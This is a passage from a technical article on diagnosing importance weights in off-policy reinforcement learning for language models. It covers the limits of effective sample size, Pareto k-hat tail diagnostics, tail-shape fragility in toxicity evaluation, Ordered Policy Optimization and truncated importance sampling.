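Kong dropped the covariance. Since $\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]=\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$, the variance of $\tilde I$ is then $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ times that of the plain average, and the ESS is $n/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$. This second moment is unknown in practice, so the final step replaces it with the batch average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight, which gives the usual formula. Kong, Liu and Wong conceded in 1994 that nothing guarantees that the dropped term is small. They considered it an advantage that the result does not involve $f$.

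The derivation also assumes independent responses from a single distribution, but an asynchronous batch often mixes responses from several versions of the model. In an example by Elvira and colleagues with three sampling distributions, the formula gave about a seventh of the true ESS, because drawing a fixed number of samples from each distribution reduced the variance, an effect the weights do not reflect.

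Survey statisticians had used the same formula long before. Kish described it in 1965 for surveys that give some respondents more weight than others, for instance because the interviewers reached too few people of their age. If the weights are fixed numbers and every answer has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$, which equals $\sigma^2/\mathrm{ESS}$. The formula is therefore exact when the weights are unrelated to the answers, but in importance sampling the weight and the averaged quantity both depend on the same response.

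### A batch of 64 weights

Suppose a batch has 64 responses, of which 63 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 30. The weights sum to 93 and their squares sum to 63 + 900 = 963, so the ESS is 93²/963, or about 9, and the ESS fraction is 0.14. The response with a weight of 30 accounts for 32% of the total weight.

If we draw two responses with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, the chance of drawing the same response twice is 1/ESS. With an ESS of 9, that chance is about one in nine, compared with one in 64 if all 64 weights were equal.

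The ESS also depends on which weights enter the formula. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, compute it from token ratios and point out that response length by itself does not lower this token-level ESS. It suits their update, which weights each token by its own ratio. The ESS of sequence weights describes an update that multiplies whole responses by those weights, so a low value is weak evidence about the variance of a token-level update. But tokens from one response share the same advantage and are not independent, so a token-level ESS of 100,000 does not mean 100,000 independent samples.

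### What the formula leaves out

Elvira and colleagues object that the formula ignores $f$, the quantity being averaged. The true ESS depends on $f$, because the same weighted responses can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. In one of their examples, the goal is to estimate the mean of a standard normal target using samples from a normal distribution with its mean shifted by $m$. In large samples, the formula gives an ESS fraction of $e^{-m^2}$, while including the dropped covariance gives $e^{-m^2}/(1+m^2)$. The formula is too high by a factor of 2 at $m=1$ and 10 at $m=3$, because the samples farthest from the target's mean on the side opposite the shift have both the largest weights and large values of $(f-I)^2$.

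The formula can also underestimate the ESS. If the samples come from a normal distribution with the right mean but twice the target's standard deviation, the formula gives an ESS fraction of 0.66. The true value for estimating the mean is 1.16, so the weighted samples are better than samples from the target itself, because the wider distribution produces more of the distant values that most affect the estimate. The formula can never give a fraction above 1, which Elvira and colleagues consider its most harmful flaw. They use the example to argue against the common belief that a low ESS always means importance sampling has failed.

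The formula does not depend on the responses themselves either. Some algorithms resample a batch, drawing responses in proportion to their weights and giving each copy the same weight. The ESS then equals the batch size, even if the batch is one response copied many times. The weights also contain no information about regions the sampler did not reach. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, note that the weights can be nearly equal when all samples lie in a flat tail of the target distribution, far from most of its probability.

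### Gradients of different sizes

In policy-gradient training, $f$ is the vector $A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, whose length varies greatly between responses. A response whose reward equals the baseline has zero advantage, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, whatever its weight. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) applies the ESS to gradients by assuming that weights and gradients are only weakly correlated. Under this assumption, the variance of the averaged gradient is roughly the variance of a single gradient divided by the ESS.

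This assumption is doubtful for language models. If a token has probability $p$, the factor $1-p$ scales the gradient with respect to the token's own logit. In the identity of Yu and colleagues, the same factor scales the distance of the token's ratio from 1. Tokens the model is uncertain about therefore tend to have larger gradients and ratios farther from 1. If heavily weighted responses contain more of these tokens, the covariance that Kong dropped is positive and the usual ESS is too high.

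The choice of baseline can have a larger effect. In the batch of 64, suppose the response with weight 30 earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ has the same length for every response. If the baseline is the average reward, 1/64, the rewarded response contributes 30 × 63/64 ≈ 29.5 units to the gradient and each of the others contributes 1/64 of a unit. The ESS formula gives 1.07 when applied to these contributions instead of the weights, so the update depends almost entirely on one response.

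Huang and colleagues derive the baseline that minimizes the variance of the weighted gradient:

$$b^\star=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2},\qquad g_i=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x_i).$$

The baseline here equals 900/963, or 0.93. The heavy response now contributes 1.96 units and each of the others 0.93, which gives an ESS of 63. The usual formula gives 9 with either baseline, because changing the baseline does not change the weights.

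This version of the ESS replaces each weight by the weight times the length of the response's gradient. Elvira and colleagues propose it for a single number $f$, using $w|f|$. The gradient version requires the length of each response's gradient, whereas ordinary training code computes only the sum of the gradients. Huang and colleagues obtain exact lengths for their baseline with negligible extra running time, so this requirement need not rule out the method. However, the lengths do not show whether two gradients point in the same direction or cancel.

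Agarwal, Vats and Elvira (2021), in *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling*, include the directions. Their multivariate ESS compares the full covariance matrix of the weighted average, $\Omega$, with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of $f$ under the target:

$$\text{M-ESS}=n\left(\frac{|\Sigma|}{|\Omega|}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $p$ is the number of averaged quantities and the bars denote determinants. In a study of how long fish could swim against an ever faster current, estimating the parameters of a statistical model took about 12,100 samples. Estimating the mean endurance at each speed to the same relative precision took 15,900, although the sampling distribution and the weights were the same. For a whole language model, the calculation breaks down. With billions of parameters and a few hundred responses, both estimated determinants are zero, so the measure could be used only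 on a few chosen summaries of the gradient.

### Batches without the extreme weights

Even for a quantity unrelated to the weights, the formula overestimates the effective sample size (ESS) when the tail is heavy. It estimates the second moment from the batch, which usually doesn't include the rare weights that contribute most of that moment. The estimate also cannot fall below 1, because the square of a sum of positive numbers is never smaller than the sum of their squares. The true ESS can be lower than that, and is zero when the variance is infinite.

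The log-normal example from the previous section, where token log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.03, shows how large the error is. The table compares the ESS based on the exact second moment with the ESS of a typical batch of 512 responses. In this batch, each sorted log weight has the value expected at its rank in a normal sample of that size.

| Tokens per response | ESS from the exact second moment | ESS computed from a typical batch |
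|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 208 | about 220 |
| 4,000 | 14 | about 39 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | about 8 |

The estimate is good at 1,000 tokens, where the batch contains enough of the relevant weights, but about 130 times too high at 10,000 tokens. An ESS of 0.06 means that, if weights and gradient sizes are unrelated, a weighted gradient divided by 512 would have about 16 times the variance of the gradient from a single on-policy response. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead prevents such large swings by keeping the average within the range of the sampled values, but it adds bias.

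An ESS of 8 out of 512 is inaccurate, but it is still low enough that anyone who sets a minimum of 10% would reject this batch. The danger is greater when the ordinary weights are almost equal and the extreme ones are very rare, because a batch can then contain no extreme weights and have a high ESS that doesn't reveal the problem.

### The case against variance-based checks

Chatterjee and Diaconis criticize the practice of estimating the variance of a weighted average from the same weighted sample. The check they analyze computes

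$$v_n(f)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i f(y_i)^2w_i^2-\frac{I_n(f)^2}{n}$$

and accepts the average once $v_n(f)$ falls below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size $n\le\varepsilon^{-2}2^{1+\varepsilon^{-3}}$ at which the check passes with probability at least $1-4\varepsilon$. This sample size is the same for every pair of distributions and every $f$ whose root mean square is at most 1. But some pairs of distributions need far more samples than others, with no upper limit, so the check must accept some averages much too early.

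For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about $2\times10^{303}$ samples, so the theorem doesn't cover realistic batches. The coin-toss example from the previous section is more practical. Nearly all the weights in a small sample are close to zero, so their estimated variance is close to zero too. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws and was a misleading measure of the actual error.

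The ESS is closely related to this check, since for $f=1$, dividing $v_n$ by the squared average weight gives $1/\mathrm{ESS}-1/n$. This division removes one weakness, because the result is no longer small just because all the weights are tiny. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect, without proof, that such self-normalized checks have the same problem. They also expect KL divergence estimates to fail, because any check that relies on an importance-sampling estimate is accurate only when importance sampling already works.

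As an alternative, they propose the largest weight's share of the total,

$$Q_n=\frac{\max_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

averaged over many repeated samples of size $n$. They suggest accepting the sample size once this average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. They prove that the average must be small whenever importance sampling works. The converse holds only under further conditions. In the coin example, the share stayed large in small samples and correctly showed that the estimate had not converged. For random paths on a 10 × 10 grid that never cross themselves, it was above 0.2 with 1,000 paths and very small with 100,000.

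A training step supplies only one batch, so engineers would have to average the share over several steps with similar policy drift. They would also have to adjust the threshold for batch size, because the share can't fall below $1/n$ in a batch of $n$ responses. With 64 responses, it can't get as low as 0.01 even if the weights are equal.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also construct a case in which their check fails. Suppose the behavior policy chooses uniformly among a million responses, while the current policy gives just over half its probability to one of them and divides the rest equally. A batch of 512 has a 0.05% chance of containing the favored response. If it doesn't, every weight is 0.5, the ESS fraction is 1 and the largest share is 1/512, even though the batch is missing the response that the current policy would produce more than half the time.

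In this case, the problem is visible in the average weight, which is 0.5 when it should be 1. This check is possible because a language model's probabilities sum to one. In many other applications of importance sampling, the weights are known only up to a constant factor, so their average can't be checked this way.

The ESS also does not show whether the average weight is far too high, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the ESS unchanged. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an ESS of 93.6 among 44,894 stroke patients, with a largest weight of $9.8\times10^{14}$. If both figures describe the same weights, the average weight was above 200 billion. Correct weights have an expected value of 1, so the probability of their average being this high is below one in 200 billion. A more likely cause is an error in the estimated probabilities of the doctors'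 treatment choices, which form the denominators of the weights.

### Entropy-based versions

The usual formula belongs to a family of measures that differ in how much they emphasize large weights. With $\bar w_i=w_i/\sum_j w_j$, the family is

$$\mathrm{ESS}_\beta=\left(\sum_i\bar w_i^{\,\beta}\right)^{1/(1-\beta)}.$$

Setting $\beta=2$ gives Kong's formula. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the measure becomes the perplexity of the weights, $\exp(-\sum_i\bar w_i\log\bar w_i)$, which is the exponential of their entropy. As $\beta$ grows without limit, it becomes one divided by the largest share. Martino and Elvira show that the whole family consists of exponentials of Rényi entropies, which ecologists use to count the effective number of species in a habitat. Increasing $\beta$ never raises the result. For the batch of 64 weights, the values are:

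| Measure | $\beta$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero weights | 0 | 64 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 31 |
| Kong's formula | 2 | 9.0 |
| Fourth-power version | 4 | 4.5 |
| One divided by the largest share | ∞ | 3.1 |

Perplexity is a poor way to detect a single dominant response. Here it is about half the batch size, even though one response holds almost a third of the weight.

*Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (Martino, Elvira and Louzada, 2016) compared several measures with the true ESS for shifted normal distributions. A measure based on the Gini coefficient came closest when the shift was small, and the reciprocal of the largest share came closest at shifts of 1 and 1.5 standard deviations. Later simulations by Martino and Elvira also favored values of $\beta$ above 2. These results support the more cautious measures when the policies differ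 substantially, but the simulations used one-dimensional distributions. None of the measures can account for a response that the batch does not contain.

### Low and high values

A low ESS means that the weight in the batch is concentrated. The largest share always lies between $1/\mathrm{ESS}$ and $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{ESS}}$, so with an ESS of 9, one response holds between 11% and 33% of the total. Equivalently, the ESS is at least the inverse of the largest share and at most the square of that inverse. Martino and Elvira print a tighter upper limit of twice the inverse, but the batch of 64 contradicts it, since its ESS is 9 and twice the inverse of its largest share is only about 6.2.

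A low effective sample size is also good evidence that the true second moment is large. The squared weights in the batch of 64 average 15. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds ten times its mean at most a tenth of the time, so if the true second moment were 1.5, at most one batch in ten would have an average this high. No similar inequality limits how often the average falls far below the true second moment, because a batch that misses the rare large weights will have a small average.

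The usual ESS thresholds are conventions and don't come from measurements of how much concentration a training run can tolerate. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* cites an ESS fraction of 10% as a common minimum, while particle filters, which track a changing quantity with weighted samples, often resample below 50%. Martino and colleagues found that weights chosen uniformly at random from all sets that sum to one have an average ESS fraction of about 0.5, which may explain the 50% threshold. Neither threshold is meaningful if the code computes the ESS after capping the weights. For example, if 63 weights are 1 and one is 30, capping the 30 at 2 raises the ESS from 9 to 63 but biases the gradient.

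Even when the ESS is correct, a high value does not mean that the gradient is accurate, because the ESS compares the batch with the same number of on-policy responses, which may themselves be too few. Elvira and colleagues give an example in which all weights equal 1, but the relative error in estimating a rare event's probability grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. If one response in a thousand earns a reward, about 60% of on-policy batches of 512 contain no rewarded response, but their ESS fraction is still 1.

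## Tail-index diagnostics

The effective sample size cannot account for extreme weights that a batch does not contain. A tail index measures how fast the largest observed weights grow from one rank to the next, which indicates how large the unobserved ones may be. The best-known version, k-hat, comes from Bayesian statistics, where simulations and theory have produced limits above which a weighted average is unreliable. Training batches often contain fewer and less independent weights than those limits assume.

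### Threshold exceedances and the tail shape

In the earlier example with two exponential distributions, the probability that the weight $e^{2x}/3$ exceeds a value $v$ is $(3v)^{-3/2}$ for every $v$ above 1/3, so doubling $v$ always divides the probability by about 2.8. A tail that falls like $v^{-1/k}$ is a Pareto tail with shape $k$, which is 2/3 here. Only moments of order below $1/k$, here 1.5, are finite, so these weights have a finite mean but infinite variance.

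Few distributions follow a power law over their whole range, so extreme value theory uses only the exceedances, which are the amounts by which the largest values exceed a threshold $u$. Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved that, for most textbook distributions, the exceedances over a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(w-u>y\mid w>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{k\,y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k}.$$

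The scale $\sigma$ describes how large the exceedances are, and the shape $k$ describes how slowly their probability falls. A positive $k$ means a power-law tail. At $k=0$ the formula becomes an exponential decay, $e^{-y/\sigma}$, and a negative $k$ means the weights have an upper limit.

The Hill estimator is a simpler way to estimate a positive $k$. With the weights sorted from largest to smallest, it is

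$$\hat k_{\text{Hill}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{w_{(i)}}{w_{(M+1)}},$$

the average logarithm of the $M$ largest weights relative to the next one down. For an exact Pareto tail, these logarithms have mean $k$, and the estimate has a standard deviation of $k/\sqrt M$, as Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025), in *Adaptive tail index estimation*, note. The Hill estimate can never be negative, so it cannot reveal an upper limit on the weights.

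### Pareto smoothed importance sampling

Vehtari and colleagues use the generalized Pareto fit both to judge a set of weights and to repair it. Their method takes the $M$ largest of $n$ weights, where

$$M=\left\lfloor\min\left(\frac n5,\;3\sqrt n\right)\right\rfloor.$$

The next weight below these serves as the threshold $u$. The software then fits $k$ and $\sigma$ to the exceedances, and the fitted shape is k-hat. Finally, it replaces the $M$ largest weights by evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. The $z$-th smallest of them becomes

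$$u+\frac{\hat\sigma}{\hat k}\left[\left(1-\frac{z-1/2}{M}\right)^{-\hat k}-1\right],$$

or the largest original weight if that is smaller. The order of the weights stays the same, but the largest one no longer depends so heavily on a single lucky or unlucky draw. Truncation is a cruder alternative, because it gives every weight above the cap the same value.

Multiplying all weights by the same number changes neither k-hat nor the ESS, so the average weight needs a separate check.

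Vehtari and colleagues also fit the tail of the product $wf$ to account for $f$, the quantity being averaged. Since $f$ can be negative, they fit both tails and use the larger $k$. A rough equivalent for a policy gradient would be to multiply each weight by the norm of that response's gradient, as in the gradient version of the ESS.

### Interpreting k-hat

The ranges of $k$ correspond to the moments that exist:

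| Tail shape | Finite moments | Consequence for a weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Third moment and lower | Errors quickly become normal, and unmodified weights work well |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Variance, but not the third moment | The central limit theorem holds, but errors grow as $k$ approaches 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | Mean, but not the variance | Smoothed weights still give useful averages and error bars |
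| 0.7 to 1 | Mean, but not the variance | Bias dominates, and error bars are too narrow |
| 1 or more | No mean | Any estimate of the mean is invalid |

Accuracy changes smoothly across these boundaries. When $k$ is well below 1/2, halving the error takes about four times as many samples. When $k$ is well above 1/2, the error of the smoothed average shrinks roughly like $n^{k-1}$, so halving it takes about ten times as many samples at $k=0.7$ and about a thousand times as many at $k=0.9$.

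The limit of 0.7 comes from comparing bias and variance. Smoothing keeps the weights from becoming arbitrarily large, which reduces variance but introduces bias. In numerical calculations with exact Pareto tails, Vehtari and colleagues found that variance accounts for most of the error when $k$ is below 0.7, so error bars based on the variance are about right. Above 0.7, bias accounts for most of the error at any sample size.

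An older version of the method, from 2017, used 0.7 for every sample size. The current version, published in 2024, adds a stricter limit for small samples. Setting $n^{k-1}$ to 0.1, for an error of roughly 10%, gives a minimum sample size of $10^{1/(1-k)}$. That is 100 samples at $k=0.5$, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 100,000 at 0.8. Solving for $k$ gives the largest acceptable value in a sample of size $n$, and the method issues a warning when k-hat exceeds

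$$\min\left(1-\frac{1}{\log_{10}n},\;0.7\right).$$

| Responses | Weights in the fitted tail | Limit for k-hat |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12 | 0.45 |
| 512 | 67 | 0.63 |
| 2,200 | 140 | 0.70 |

*Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the same rule and also switches to a constant limit of 0.7 at about 2,200 samples. The 10 in these formulas is a convention that fits the simulations. Vehtari and colleagues also roughly estimate effective sample size from k-hat alone, as $n/10^{k/(1-k)}$, which equals 10 when $k$ is exactly at the sample-size limit. A batch that just passes the test may therefore be only about as informative as ten on-policy responses.

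Vehtari and colleagues also tested the 0.7 limit on real data. They fitted models that predict the levels of 105 proteins in 283 breast cancer tumors. They used importance weights to estimate how well each model would predict a tumor left out of the fitting, then checked the estimates by refitting the models without that tumor. The error bars were accurate when k-hat was below 0.7 and too narrow when it was above. When the models assumed normally distributed measurement errors, k-hat exceeded the limit in 352 of the roughly 30,000 cases. Switching to a distribution that tolerates outliers better reduced this to 53, so in this study a high k-hat also helped to identify a poorly chosen model.

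### The log-normal example

In the earlier log-normal example, where token log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.03, all moments of the sequence weights are finite. Their true tail shape is 0, but the estimates from a batch are far from 0. The table compares the exact ESS with both estimators' results for the 67 largest of 512 sequence weights, using the values expected in a typical batch.

| Tokens per response | Exact ESS | Hill estimate | Generalized Pareto fit |
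|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 208 | 0.48 | about 0.3 |
| 4,000 | 14 | 0.95 | about 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 1.5 | about 1.2 |

Both tail-index estimates are below the limit of 0.63 for the batch of 1,000-token responses and above it for the batch of 10,000-token responses. At 4,000 tokens, the Hill estimate is clearly above the limit, while the generalized Pareto estimate is close to it. The Hill estimates are larger because the Hill estimator assumes a pure power law above the threshold, whereas the generalized Pareto distribution has a second adjustable parameter.

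An estimate above 1 cannot be the true tail shape of importance weights, because their mean always exists, but it is still a correct warning about this batch. The 67 largest weights run from about 0.3 to about 100, and over that range they are spaced much like draws from a distribution without a mean. Their sum depends mainly on the few largest, so a second batch could give a very different sum. The log-normal tail becomes thin only at values too rare to appear among 512 responses. The Hill estimate would fall below 0.7 only with about two billion responses.

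Vehtari and colleagues show the same effect with weights that have a finite upper limit. They drew 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution to estimate averages under a normal distribution, in up to 1,024 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, k-hat rose past 0.7 and then past 1. At 128 dimensions, all but a few samples had weights of practically zero. At 1,024 dimensions, the upper limit on the weights was about $2\times10^{77}$, far larger than any weight in the sample.

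When a sample is large enough to reach the limit, k-hat falls. In another of their tests, three pairs of distributions gave k-hat values of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.64 with 100 draws, and 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28 with 100,000 draws. The pair with the negative value had bounded weights. A k-hat value therefore describes a pair of policies at a particular batch size, so values from different batch sizes are not directly comparable.

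Token ratios give a very different Hill estimate, 0.015 from 512 of them, because their logarithms vary so little. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, proved that if the weight for several variables together has a finite moment of some order, then so does the weight for any one of them. The same argument applies to the opening of a response, so the weight of the full response cannot have a lighter tail than the weight of its first hundred tokens. A low k-hat for token ratios therefore does not indicate how heavy the tail of their product is.

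A high k-hat does not prove that an update is harmful. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of fast approximations for Bayesian regression, predicts that k-hat will rise with the number of dimensions and says that an approximation with a high value can still be useful. Yao and colleagues also note that an approximation can locate the center of a distribution well even if it represents the whole distribution badly. Similarly, a token-level update could improve a model even when the k-hat of the sequence weights is above 1.

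### Small and mixed batches

With 64 responses, the fit uses only 12 weights. The standard deviation of the fitted shape is about $(1+k)/\sqrt M$, which for $k=0.7$ is 0.49 with 64 responses and 0.21 with 512. The 2017 version by Vehtari and colleagues reduces this noise by pulling the estimate toward 0.5, as if ten additional tail weights had indicated that value:

$$\hat k_{\text{adjusted}}=\frac{M\hat k+10\times0.5}{M+10}.$$

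For 512 responses, the adjustment only lowers the 1.2 in the table to about 1.1. For 64 responses, the ten imaginary weights count for almost half of the result and pull it toward a value above the limit of 0.45. A batch of this size therefore passes only if its unadjusted estimate is below about 0.40.

Tail-index diagnostics can miss a single extreme weight in a small batch. The batch of 64 from the previous section, with 63 weights of 1 and one of 30, has a Hill estimate of $\log(30)/12=0.28$, well below the limit. The generalized Pareto fit has no sensible solution because 11 of the 12 exceedances are zero. The ESS of 9 shows the problem clearly, so k-hat should not replace ESS.

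GRPO often samples fewer than 20 responses per prompt, which leaves at most three weights for the tail. A useful fit must therefore combine responses to many prompts, and these responses may differ greatly in length and difficulty. Suppose that 10% of 512 responses have 10,000 tokens and the rest have 1,000, with the same variation per token as before. Only about two of the 67 largest weights come from the long responses. The Hill estimate averages about 0.5, which passes the test, although the exact ESS is 0.6. This happens because the short responses determine the estimate, even though the long ones contribute almost the entire second moment. Fitting short and long responses separately would avoid this error, but each fit would have fewer weights.

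Using every token ratio instead gives a larger sample, but tokens from the same response are not independent. Extreme value theory also holds for many kinds of dependent sequences, although the estimates are noisier. To compensate, the 2017 version enlarges the tail to $M=\min(n/5,\,3\sqrt{n/R})$, where $R$ is the effective sample size divided by the actual sample size $n$. If five million tokens contain as much information as 50,000 independent ones, $R$ is 0.01 and the tail contains about 67,000 ratios instead of 6,700. The larger tail makes the estimate for token ratios less noisy, but that estimate still does not describe the sequence weights.

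The k-hat fit has to use the original weights, before capping. After capping, many of the largest weights equal the cap, so the fit reflects the cap instead of the policies. The estimate can then become strongly negative, which would normally indicate harmless, bounded weights.

### The choice of threshold

The result also depends on how many weights count as the tail. Using too few makes the estimate noisy, and using too many brings in ordinary weights that do not follow the tail's distribution. In the log-normal example with 10,000 tokens, the Hill estimate is 1.5 from the top 67 weights, 1.2 from the top 20 and 1.1 from the top 10. All three exceed the limit, but in a less extreme case, whether the batch passes could depend on this choice.

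Vehtari and colleagues tested several methods that choose the threshold from the data, and found that these made k-hat more variable than their fixed rule. Lederer and colleagues propose a data-driven rule for the Hill estimator that needs few assumptions and has guarantees for finite samples. It compares the estimates from a small grid of tail sizes and looks for a size at which the bias is still no larger than the random error. Up to the ideal tail size, the error is at most $2kV$ with probability $1-\delta$, where

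$$V\le\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}+\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}.$$

For 67 weights and 95% confidence, the guarantee allows an error almost as large as $k$ itself. It also requires a true power-law tail, which log-normal weights do not have. The rule is better suited to weights collected over many training steps than to a single batch.

### False positives in language-model evaluation

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily these problems produce convincing but false results. Zhou applied the same generalized Pareto fit to the toxicity of text rather than to importance weights. Zhou asked whether two models with the same average toxicity, and the same average over their most toxic tenth of completions, could still differ in tail shape. Four language models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 prompts, and the Detoxify classifier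 scored every completion.

Before the full runs, Zhou set five conditions for a valid comparison. The two models must have practically equal means and averages in the worst tenth. Each must have at least 500 exceedances. The generalized Pareto distribution must pass a goodness-of-fit test. The estimated shape must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points. A difference then counts only if it is larger than 0.10 and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

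In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which gave 100 exceedances, adding random noise to one model's input appeared to have a large effect. It raised the estimated shape from 0.69 to 0.97, and the data passed the goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

Those larger estimates were also wrong. Detoxify scores lie between 0 and 1, and very toxic texts all receive scores close to 1. At the 95th percentile, the four models had estimated shapes from 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate extremely heavy tails, but three of the four fits failed the goodness-of-fit test. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, all four fits at the 99th percentile passed. Their estimated shapes were between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were light.

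One pair of models still seemed to differ, by 0.139, but only with the threshold at the 97th percentile. One of the two estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds, which was larger than the difference, so the comparison failed the stability condition. None of the six pairs met all the conditions. A second score, based on how improbable each text was under another model, failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model. Its tail contained program code, website boilerplate and odd fragments as well as ordinary prose, and no single distribution fitted the mixture. Training batches that combine different kinds of prompts could have the same problem.

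Zhou's protocol has so far only rejected claims on real data, so its ability to recognize a genuine difference rests on simulations. In those, it found a true difference of 0.15 about 80% to 90% of the time with 1,000 to 1,500 exceedances per model. The study also gives a minimum number of exceedances for detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two tail shapes with average $\bar k$:

$$M\ge\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+\bar k)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

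Distinguishing a shape of 0.5 from one of 0.7, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detection, takes about 1,000 tail weights per condition, or 15 batches of 512 responses. An engineer can use the estimated shape (k-hat) from a single batch to tell 0.3 from 1.2, but a change from 0.5 to 0.7 between two training steps is probably noise.

### Ordered Policy Optimization

Tail shapes can also guide the update itself. Cho and Xu (2026) argue in *Ordered Policy Optimization* that PPO's usual clipping range, which accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, is a poor test of reliability because it is applied to each ratio in isolation. The average depends on how often very large ratios occur.

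Their theorem concerns the average of $X$, the ratio times the advantage, over $n$ independent samples. If the ratio's tail shape is below 1/2, the probability that this average misses its true value by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{n\,\epsilon^2}.$$

If $X$ has finite variance, the average of $n$ independent samples differs from $\mathbb{E}X$ by at least $\epsilon$ with probability at most $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(n\epsilon^2)$. If the tail shape is below 1/3, this probability is also at most $C\,\mathbb{E}|X-\mathbb{E}X|^3/(n^{3/2}\epsilon^3)$ for some constant $C$. With 100 times as many samples, the first bound becomes 100 times smaller and the second 1,000 times smaller. The first bound is Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result, so the theorem mainly connects known bounds to the tail shape. The theorem also requires that the advantages are not too heavy-tailed,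 which bounded rewards would guarantee. The independence assumption is harder to satisfy for tokens from the same response.

Cho and Xu illustrate the argument with a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and an exact formula for every quantity. The old policy chooses actions from a normal distribution, and the new policy has almost twice the variance, which gives the ratios a tail shape of 0.49. Most ratios lie outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, yet the weighted average has finite variance. If we ignore a small change in the mean action, the second moment of the ratios is about 3.6, which corresponds to an ESS fraction of 0.28 in a very large sample. The example supports the claim that many ratios can fall outside the range without ruining an estimate, although 0.49 is close to 0.5, where the variance becomes infinite.

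They also prove that no new policy in this problem can keep every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, because the ratio of two different normal densities always becomes extreme far from the center. This part of the argument does not apply to language models, because they choose from a finite vocabulary and a small change in their parameters can keep all token ratios within that range.

The proposed method, Ordered Policy Optimization (OPO), sorts the ratios in each minibatch and selects the most extreme ones, using Pareto smoothing's rule for $M$ to set how many. It selects the largest ratios for samples with a positive advantage and the smallest for samples with a negative advantage. Each selected ratio receives a target from a fixed generalized Pareto distribution with shape 0.33, and a penalty in the loss pulls the ratio toward its target. OPO never estimates $k$ during training, because Cho and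 Xu consider minibatch estimates too unstable.

They tested OPO on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on Atari video games. Neither involves a language model, and each ratio concerns a single action, so the results say little about products of thousands of token ratios. They do show that clipping does not prevent heavy tails, because it does not force the ratios themselves back into the range. The fitted shapes during PPO training were:

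| Simulated robot | Fitted tail shape | Correlation between fitted and observed quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.465 | 0.980 |
| Walker2d | 0.513 | 0.961 |
| Hopper | 0.522 | 0.978 |
| Humanoid | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Ant | 0.963 | 0.871 |
| HumanoidStandup | 1.002 | 0.817 |

The fit was worst for the two robots with the heaviest estimated tails, so those two estimates are the least reliable. Under OPO, a target shape of 0.33 produced fitted shapes between 0.22 and 0.34, and a target of 0.70 produced shapes between 0.51 and 0.66. OPO therefore influences the tail but does not match the target exactly.

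OPO was among the strongest methods on the six robot tasks. A target shape of 0.33 gave a higher average score than 0.49 or 0.70 on five of them, as the theorem would suggest, but scores varied greatly between the five repetitions. On HalfCheetah, the average was 5,240 (standard deviation 1,971) for a target of 0.33 and 3,564 (standard deviation 2,144) for 0.49. On Atari, with three repetitions per game, OPO's median improvement over PPO was 63%, compared with 49% for Simple Policy Optimization, which uses the same kind of penalty but allows every ratio the same distance from 1.

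## The theory of truncated importance sampling

Ordered Policy Optimization changes the policy so that its ratios follow a chosen distribution more closely. Truncation, an older and simpler remedy, replaces every weight above a cap with the cap and leaves the policy unchanged.

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, studied the estimator

$$\hat I_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min(w_i,\tau_n)\,f(y_i),$$

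where $\tau_n$ is the cap for a sample of size $n$. Its mean squared error tends to zero if the cap grows without limit but more slowly than the sample, so that $\tau_n\to\infty$ and $\tau_n/n\to0$. The square of $f$ must have a finite mean under the current policy, but the weights may have infinite variance.

Ionides recommends $\tau_n=\sqrt n$ as a general choice. This gives a cap of about 23 for 512 sequence weights and 1,000 for a million token ratios. The latter cap would rarely affect token ratios, because a ratio can exceed 1,000 only if the behavior policy gave the token a probability below 0.001.

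### Bias and variance at a given cap

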